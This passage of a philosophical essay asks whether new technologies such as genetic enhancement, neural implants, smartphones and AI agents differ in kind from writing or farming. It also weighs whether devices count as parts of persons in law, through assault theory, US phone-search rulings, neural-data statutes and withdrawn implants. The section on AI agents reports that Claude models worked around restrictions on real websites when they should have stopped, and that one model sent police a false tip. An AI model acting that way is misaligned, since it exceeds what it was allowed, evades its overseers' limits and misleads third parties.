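The army example supports only part of Christakis's conclusion. Companies stayed the same size while armies grew to millions of soldiers, which took writing, railways and radio. A technology can transform what people do together without changing how many comrades a soldier can know. And if a change counts as new only when it gives people a new brain, farming and print weren't new either, so the test can't distinguish a period of upheaval from a quiet one. Christakis accepts that the internet is changing social life in other ways, such as through Wikipedia, which pools the knowledge of thousands of strangers.

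### The case for a break

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) accepts that humans have never lived without technology and asks what is different about modern technology. He starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth and net the sea without ever exhausting either. On Jonas's reading, the Greeks thought human action could do no lasting harm to nature, so they had to answer only for what they did to the people around them.

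Jonas thinks modern technology ended this. People can now harm the whole living world, and the effects of what they do reach people who aren't born yet. These effects are irreversible and add up, so each generation acts in conditions its predecessors never faced. He concludes that "the lessons of experience are powerless", which directly contradicts the Relevance Thesis.

He exaggerates the contrast. Irrigation probably ruined much of southern Mesopotamia's farmland with salt long before Sophocles was born. But that damage was local, and people could farm elsewhere. Nuclear weapons and the burning of fossil fuels threaten everyone at once, and there has been no previous nuclear winter to learn from. This change from local to global danger is probably the clearest difference in kind in the history of technology, though it has little to do with phones or implants.

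Jonas also worried about technology that people use on themselves, including life extension, genetic control of future people, and electrodes in the brain. He thought it a short step from relieving a patient's distress to making difficult people easier for society to manage, and asked whether schools would give children drugs to make them want to learn. His worries have come true only in part. Surgeons have implanted brain electrodes in more than a hundred thousand people, but nearly all were patients with illnesses such as Parkinson's, and no government uses electrodes to pacify its citizens. Millions of American children take drugs that help them concentrate, but doctors prescribe them for a diagnosed disorder.

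In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) identifies a more specific change, which occurs when parents choose their children's genes. Parents have always shaped their children, but largely by talking to them, so a child can answer back and, as an adult, reject what they wanted for her. She can't argue with a gene, and she can never change places with the people who designed her. Habermas thinks people can treat each other as equals only if no one is permanently dependent on another in this way. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can assume the child would agree.

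Critics accuse Habermas of thinking that genes determine who people become. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that his argument is about how someone understands herself once she knows that others planned part of her, which could matter even if the genes had little effect. Habermas concedes that a daughter who enjoys the musical talent her parents chose for her is in much the same position as one who takes up the family trade. He also asks why people shouldn't say "so what?", as they eventually did about Copernicus and Darwin. His objection depends on cases where children don't want what their parents planned.

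Those children would not be the first whose parents deliberately and permanently altered them. For centuries, many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet to please someone other than the girl. Habermas could answer that foot-binding altered a girl who already existed, while editing an embryo alters what she starts from. That difference is real and may affect how she thinks of herself. But the main reason to condemn foot-binding is that parents shouldn't permanently limit a child to suit themselves, and this applies equally to editing embryos. The question is already a practical one, since, as Wienmeister notes, the researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

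The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar judges enhancements by how far they go, as Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar approves of *moderate* enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects *radical* enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. His examples of the present limit are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. He worries that people who went far past these limits would stop caring about much of what they now value. If they could live for many centuries, they might lose their attachment to those they love now, or become so afraid of death that they hardly dared to cross a road. They might be glad of the change afterwards, but only because it had altered the standards they judged by.

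Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time, since becoming a parent, a soldier or a doctor also changes what a person cares about. He thinks radical enhancement is different because a would-be doctor can watch other doctors, but nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so the choice is "doubly unknown". He recommends going by moderate steps and taking stock after each one. This is sensible advice, but it exposes a weakness in Agar's line. If "possible for humans" means possible at the time, a long enough series of moderate enhancements will reach any level without any single step counting as radical. Agar could answer by fixing the limit where it is today, since the pond example shows that a boundary can be real even if people cross it gradually.

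Sparrow (2015) makes the strongest argument from speed in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, where he asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as consumer electronics. People replace an outdated phone, but someone whose parents selected her as an embryo keeps the genes they selected. An implant may also be hard to replace because surgery leaves scars. In his example, getting a USB port in the back of her neck might damage the nerves a person needs for the next type of connector. People would then be at their peak, compared with others, for two or three years in their early twenties, rather than the twenty or thirty years they might have now. Those born a few years later might have abilities that no amount of education could give their elders.

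Sparrow says this depends on how fast enhancements improve. If improvements took decades, he thinks people might accept falling behind, as they already do with age. Cochlear implants suggest that updating may be easier than he fears, because users can replace the outer processor without replacing the implanted electrodes. So far, no enhancement of healthy people has improved fast enough to start the race he describes.

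### Past and present changes compared

The table applies the six features to three past changes and three present ones. "Neural implants" means devices connected to the brain or nerves.

| | Writing | Farming | The pill | Smartphones | Neural implants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters body or genes | Brain, through learning | Both | Body | Brain, through habit | Body | No |
| Can't be undone | True of societies | True of societies | A user can stop; the social effects last | A user can stop, at a rising cost | Surgeons can remove most of them, with some risk | A user can stop, so far |
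| Faster than a generation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Acts by its own judgement | No | No | No | Slightly | Slightly | Yes |
| Someone else controls it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Largely | Largely | Largely |
| Changes what people value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | In some patients | Too early to tell |

Farming changed the human body long ago, and the contraceptive pill changes it too, so altering the body doesn't set the present apart from the past. According to BioEdge (2025), the British columnist Mary Harrington calls the pill the first transhumanist technology because it interrupts normal functioning, whereas earlier medicine tried to restore it. If she is right, this new kind of change began in about 1960, and later biomedical enhancements continue it. The boundary between medicine and enhancement is also vague. Caffeine is a drug that makes people more alert, but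 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* observes that drinking coffee is a social practice that nobody thinks of as medicine.

Recent technologies have spread much faster than ancient ones. Farming spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year, and five thousand years after the invention of writing only about one adult in eight could read. More than six million American women were taking the pill within five years of its US approval. The iPhone came out in 2007, and by 2023 more than half the people in the world owned a smartphone. However, radio also spread very quickly, so rapid change is about a century old.

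It is hard to tell whether a technology has changed people's values or only their options. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that where American states gave young single women access to the pill earlier, women married later and more of them trained as doctors and lawyers. Some may have wanted those careers all along. But the pill, like writing, also changed people's ideas about how to live, so technology that changes what people value is not new.

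Control by someone else is a more promising candidate for what is new. A company can change an app on a billion phones overnight, whereas a king could ban a book and burn the copies he found but couldn't change the words in every copy. The company can also show each owner something different, based on a record of what she has looked at before. Broadcasters controlled what came out of a radio, but everyone who tuned in heard the same programme, and the radio kept no record of who was listening. Levy discusses a related worry, that people online will meet only those who think as they do, and replies that writing already let people choose distant friends over their neighbours. He is right that the tendency is old, but letter-writers picked their own correspondents, while software owned by someone else makes much of the choice on a phone.

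### Tools that act for their owners

An AI agent goes further than the self-adapting tools that Clark looked forward to in 2000, because it can also act while its user isn't looking. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with a competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

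Such a program acts by its own judgement in the sense that the user gives it a general aim and it chooses the steps, including some that neither the user nor its makers foresaw. It doesn't have to be conscious to do this. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. These models weren't personal agents acting for customers, but like such agents they were filling in forms on sites that other people run.

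Delegation is ancient, but a tool that takes over the deciding as well as the labour is new. Defenders of continuity can reasonably argue that agents only give many people what a few had before. Rich people have always had stewards, secretaries and brokers to act for them, and a shepherd's dog uses its own judgement about sheep. But these people and animals aren't tools. Aristotle did call a slave a living tool, but when he imagined shuttles that would weave by themselves and leave masters with no need of slaves, he offered this as a fantasy.

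Unlike human staff, who make different mistakes from one another, ten million agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake on the same day. A company could also change how all of them behave with one update. Nobody has had to manage staff like that, so the history of delegation is only a partial guide.

This makes agents the best candidate in the table for a difference in kind, although there is still little evidence that they are changing human life, since most of their users have had them for only a few months. It also gives another reason to doubt that the continuity view follows from our always having been cyborgs. The more an agent does without its user, the less it resembles Otto's notebook, which did nothing until he opened it. If agents aren't parts of people, we can learn little about them from our long history of having tools as parts.

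For simple errands, agents resemble the original cyborg, which was also supposed to work without attention. An agent that notices when food is running low and orders more does for a kitchen what Clynes and Kline's controller was meant to do for blood pressure. But the controller had a fixed target and one way of reaching it, whereas an agent told to keep the household running has to work out what that involves, and may get it wrong in ways its owner did not think to forbid.

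### Arguing from past changes to the next one

Writing and farming changed people enormously, and people came through it, but that doesn't make the next change nothing special, because the size of past changes doesn't tell us what the next one will be like. Sparrow imagines philosophers in the middle of a long peace under China's Ming dynasty enthusing about a future without war. He is criticising people who expect progress in computing to accelerate for ever, but the example works equally well against people who expect only familiar kinds of change.

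Blackford suggests that if our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might have prevented changes that we are now glad of. He takes this as a reason to be open to the future, but it is equally a reason to discount our approval of past changes, because those changes shaped our judgment. For example, Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory. Hardly anyone today can recite a long epic, and few of us mind because we have books, but a preliterate poet might have minded very much.

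Even where the continuity view is correct, it isn't reassuring. The comparison with farming could be a reason to prepare for trouble, since in many places the first farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had worse teeth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Beyond Humanity*, Buchanan himself doesn't claim that an enhancement necessarily leaves a person better off. Levy says that familiar problems such as inequality and surveillance remain serious however long people have been cyborgs.

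The opposite mistake is to treat every new device as a break with the past. Eskow (2010), in *Moral Questions in the Ancient Art of Human Enhancement*, quotes Allan Young, a British engineer who said in 1933 that radio had revolutionized how people spread thoughts and how fast. Radio did change politics and entertainment, but writers have since made similar claims about so many inventions that the claims no longer help identify the important ones. They also encourage people to discard what they already know.

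A woman who gives an AI agent access to her bank account can learn a lot from how employers have long dealt with stewards. She can limit what it spends, ask for regular spending reports, and insist on approving large transactions. But while an employer can reasonably check less after a year of honest service, she shouldn't, because the company may have replaced the model since she last checked.

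## What would follow in law and ethics if devices are parts of persons

If a company's new model wastes her money, the woman with the AI agent can complain that the company broke a contract. If the agent were part of her mind, the company would have altered her without asking. The law treats these wrongs very differently. Someone who smashes a laptop usually has to pay for it, while someone who breaks an arm may go to prison.

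Because people rely on phones and implants and keep private information on them, many of the protections they want for these devices are justified whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Only a few protections require the claim that devices are literally parts of people.

### Whether damaging a laptop could be assault

The best-known argument for one of those few comes from Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

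1. Anyone who intentionally harms a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties commits personal assault.
2. Outside devices can partly constitute those faculties, if they are well enough integrated with her.
3. So someone who intentionally compromises such a device plausibly commits personal assault.

They don't try to prove the second premise and ask only that people take the conclusion seriously. Chalmers has drawn a similar conclusion about phone theft. In a passage that appears in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, he says that if minds extend, stealing a phone would be "more akin to assault".

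Carter and Palermos count a device as integrated with its user only if the two keep affecting each other during the task. A laptop can pass this test when someone writes on it, but phone numbers saved on a SIM card fail because the user only reads them. Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malware wrecks two men's laptops. One laptop is new, and the other is two years old, with folders, shortcuts and settings that its owner has arranged to suit how he works. On their view, the hacker has damaged the first man's property and assaulted the second man.

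If a hacker does the same thing to two men's laptops, knowing nothing about either man, and only one laptop counts as part of its owner, the law could still treat that attack as the worse crime. A punch that happens to kill is already a worse crime than one that leaves a bruise. But a jury would have to decide from a man's folders and shortcuts whether his laptop had become part of him.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Carter and Palermos call it a definition and rely on an English ruling about whether psychiatric injury can be bodily harm. The judges said that bodily injury may include injury to the "parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos read this as defining the person by what his parts do, but the judges were still talking about parts of his body. They extended protection to the brain, which does little to justify extending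 it to a bag with a laptop in it.

An obvious objection is that people can replace a laptop but not an arm. Carter and Palermos reasonably answer that once artificial limbs work as well as natural ones, someone who destroys a natural arm will still have committed assault, even though the victim can get a new one. But they concede that most people can now restore a laptop from a backup within hours, so they shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and backups. If a thief takes a woman's phone and she has replaced and restored it by the evening, their account implies that the thief probably hasn't assaulted her.

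Carter and Palermos also discuss Neil Harbisson. At a demonstration in 2012, police tried to pull off his antenna because they thought he was filming them. Carter and Palermos think that if the police had left his body unharmed but damaged the antenna so that it scrambled his colours, calling this property damage would show a prejudice in favour of biological parts. Most people would probably agree that this would be worse than breaking a camera.

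The law can treat interference with an object as an attack on a person without a theory of the mind. Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician, was queuing at a hotel buffet when a manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that he couldn't be served. In 1967 the Texas Supreme Court held that this was battery, although nobody had touched Fisher's body or thought the plate was part of it, because the plate was so closely connected with his person. Grabbing the antenna fixed to Harbisson's skull would be a much clearer case of battery, so his example does little to show that someone in another country could assault a person by interfering with their laptop.

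In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) doubts that the new category of "extended assault" would make any moral difference. Either it only gives the damage a new name, or it assumes that people have a stronger right against assault than against property damage, which he thinks is a mistake. A shove is an assault, but it is a much smaller wrong than burning the only copy of someone's novel. If he is right, we should ask how much harm the hacker did to each man, and the second man can show that he lost more without claiming that his laptop was part of him.

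### What courts have said about phones

Carter and Palermos see signs that judges are moving toward their view. Their main example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. California* (2014). Police stopped David Riley for a traffic violation, arrested him, searched his phone and found evidence against him. American police can usually search without a warrant whatever an arrested person is carrying, to protect themselves and keep the person from destroying evidence. All nine justices agreed that this power doesn't cover the data on a phone.

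Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos think the remark betrays "some clear sympathy" with the idea of extended cognition. But Roberts was joking about how constantly people carry phones, and the joke depends on the visitor being mistaken. His reasons for the ruling were that data can't hurt an officer and that a phone holds far more private information than a wallet. Justice Samuel Alito added that nobody used to carry so much on paper.

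Riley v. California lets police search a phone once they have a warrant, as they can search a desk or a diary. No ordinary warrant would let them make Riley testify to the same facts, because the Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. If the phone were part of his mind, someone would have to explain why a warrant is enough to search it.

In *Carpenter v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) considered the records phone companies keep of which antennas a phone connects to. Prosecutors had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The justices held, five to four, that getting such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant. Roberts repeated the line about anatomy, but he also compared the tracking to fastening an ankle monitor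 to the phone's user, and an ankle monitor is not part of the person wearing it. Most people never see these records, so they wouldn't count as part of Carpenter's mind even on a generous reading of Clark and Chalmers. The decision requires only the premise that the records reveal a great deal about people who have little real choice about creating them.

The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026. A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on phones that had been within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, and police narrowed these to nine and then to three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The justices held six to three that police had conducted a search, and left a lower court to decide whether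 the warrant was valid.

Police had obtained records of only two hours of each suspect's movements, so the amount of information can't explain this decision, though it explains the earlier ones. Justice Elena Kagan replied in the majority opinion that the Fourth Amendment applies even before police have learned a lot, and that police could pick their two hours from a record of nearly everything.

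This opinion also comes closer than the others to describing something like Otto's notebook. Google's users could look up where they had been and correct the entries, and Kagan called the record a "personal journal", more the user's own than the phone companies' files were. Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court compared it to emails, photographs and calendars, not to memories. The Fourth Amendment has protected people's "papers" since 1791 without requiring anyone to show that those papers are part of their owner.

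### Laws on brain data

Some recent laws give special protection to the mind, but they do so by protecting the nervous system and data from it. In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment and then bought one of the company's headsets. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information.

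If minds extend into devices, that boundary is in the wrong place. A consumer headset gives a crude indication of whether its wearer is concentrating, while her notes app may contain what she thinks of her husband. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos argues that the contents of well-integrated devices could be "mental data", which the law should protect as it protects what is in the brain. He suggests that this protection might be absolute, or that companies should encrypt devices so well that nobody else could read them, even if the law required access. He admits that such protection would do harm if police were trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

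Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, objects to treating thoughts and files alike. Someone lost on a mountain at night might well give up her hazy memory of the path before the route saved on her phone, but she would still find it worse for someone to read her thoughts than her files. Capriati suspects that people value their thoughts partly because words never capture them completely, whereas a file is already in words or pictures. Many people do feel this way, but they also guard their diaries fiercely, and a diary is entirely in words. It is simpler to protect information according to how much it reveals. By that standard, many phones deserve at least as much protection as a headset, whether or not a phone is part of a person.

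### The ethical parity principle

Levy, who argued in "Cyborgs-R-Us" that humans have long been cyborgs, has proposed a general rule for such cases. Heinrichs (2017) quotes its two versions in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*. In the strong version, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the props someone thinks with is ethically on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal, and so needs the same justification. In the weak version, the two are on a par only as far as our reasons for worrying about altering the brain also apply to altering the props. The weak version doesn't require the mind to extend into the environment, so someone who believes in embedded cognition can accept it.

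Heinrichs points out that the strong version tacitly assumes that everything contributing to a mind has the same moral value. He doubts this, and uses one of Clark's own examples to show why. A baseball fielder catches a fly ball by running so that it seems to move in a straight line, which makes the ball part of a loop with his eyes and legs. Nobody thinks the ball deserves the same protection as his legs. So even someone who accepts that Otto's notebook is part of his remembering needs a further argument to conclude that tearing a page is as bad as damaging his brain.

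Heinrichs proposes that the protection a tool deserves should depend partly on how hard it is to replace. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) doubts that replaceability should matter so much. The criterion does have odd results, since most people can manage with one kidney, yet stealing the other would still be terrible.

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that direct interventions in the brain, unlike changes to a person's surroundings, bypass her own capacities and leave her with mental states that she controls less and that reflect her less. Levy replies that only the effect on the person matters, not the means. Both have a point. Someone who takes a woman's phone leaves her able to notice, object and buy another, while a drug could change whether she wants to object. But an app that quietly reorders what she reads may be as hard to notice as a drug.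 Whether she can detect and resist the change seems to matter more than whether it starts inside or outside her skull.

### A prison that takes away phones

In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of the extended mind to prisons and the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds that they haven't agreed to. Critics often say that making offenders undergo brain stimulation would violate this right in a way that prison doesn't.

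A man starting a two-year prison sentence hands over a phone containing his appointments, contacts and ten years of notes. If his mind is entirely in his head, taking the phone interferes with it only if the loss affects him, for example by making him confused or depressed. If the phone is part of his mind, taking it is interference even if he copes well. His lawyer then wouldn't have to prove any mental effect, though such effects would still affect how serious the interference was.

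This doesn't make the confiscation wrong. Prisons already take away people's liberty, and they have a good reason to take phones, which prisoners could use to threaten witnesses. But that reason only justifies stopping his calls, so the prison could print his notes for him. The argument for printing them is just as strong if they aren't part of him and he merely depends on them.

Treating brains and external devices alike can also make people less careful about interfering with brains. Tesink and colleagues conclude that if minds extend beyond the brain, brain devices do not pose a uniquely serious threat to mental integrity. Someone who sees nothing wrong with confiscating phones could infer that compulsory brain stimulation is acceptable too. Tesink and colleagues note that a separate right to bodily integrity may still count against it.

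A school that locks phones away until the afternoon is easier to justify. Clark and Chalmers didn't think Otto lost the beliefs stored in his notebook when he left it behind to shower, so they needn't think a pupil loses hers when her phone is locked away for seven hours. Teaching also changes children's brains, so treating phones like parts of the brain wouldn't make it very hard to justify a ban that helps pupils learn to do things unaided. A child with diabetes whose glucose sensor sends readings to her phone has the strongest claim to an exception, because she could become seriously ill without it, whether or not the phone is part of her.

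### When the company withdraws the device

The Argus II, a retinal implant from the California company Second Sight, was the closest thing yet to a sense run by a company. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small processor on the wearer's belt, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and edges, which was enough for some of them to find a doorway. More than 350 blind people had a Second Sight implant. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

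Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. When the processor of a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke, the company couldn't help him, and he got his artificial vision back only by finding a spare elsewhere. Another user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan and struggled to find out whether the scanner was safe with the implant. Both men's electrodes stayed in their eyes because surgery to remove them also carried risks.

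Tesink and colleagues discuss Patient R, a woman whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years, its maker ran short of money and had her give it up. She had come to feel inseparable from it and was still distressed years later. On the ordinary view, the company may have wronged her by causing that distress, but on the extended view it removed part of her mind, which would have been an interference even if she had recovered quickly.

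But even if the extended view gives Perk a right not to have his implant damaged, it doesn't obviously give him a right to have it maintained for ever. Second Sight only stopped supporting it. His claim is stronger if it rests on dependence. The company persuaded people to have surgery for a device that only it could repair, so it owed them a plan for what would happen if the company failed. Regulators could require implant makers to set aside money for support, stock spare parts, and release designs and software to someone else if they close.

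Phones raise the same problem in a milder form. In March 2025 Google said that a technical fault had deleted some people's location histories, which Kagan later called a personal journal. Users who had turned on encrypted backups could recover theirs. Even if the records were part of their minds, the deletion wasn't assault under Carter and Palermos's definition, because Google didn't intend it. A duty to keep reliable backups would have helped these users more than a new criminal offense.

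The strong claim, that devices are parts of persons, would make more difference to what people can sign away. Terms of service commonly let a company close an account when it chooses, and a customer who clicks "agree" accepts that risk to her property. People can't so easily consent in advance to losing part of themselves. A surgical patient can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, even if she has signed a consent form. If an account were part of its owner, a clause letting the company delete it at will would seem to deny her the same right to withdraw consent.

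Creditors would also be unable to seize a debtor's laptop, just as they can't seize her kidney. American bankruptcy law already protects some devices because debtors need them, so judges don't have to decide whether the devices are parts of persons. Under the federal rules, a debtor can keep health aids that a professional has prescribed, such as a wheelchair or hearing aids, however much they are worth, while her computer is protected only up to a dollar limit.
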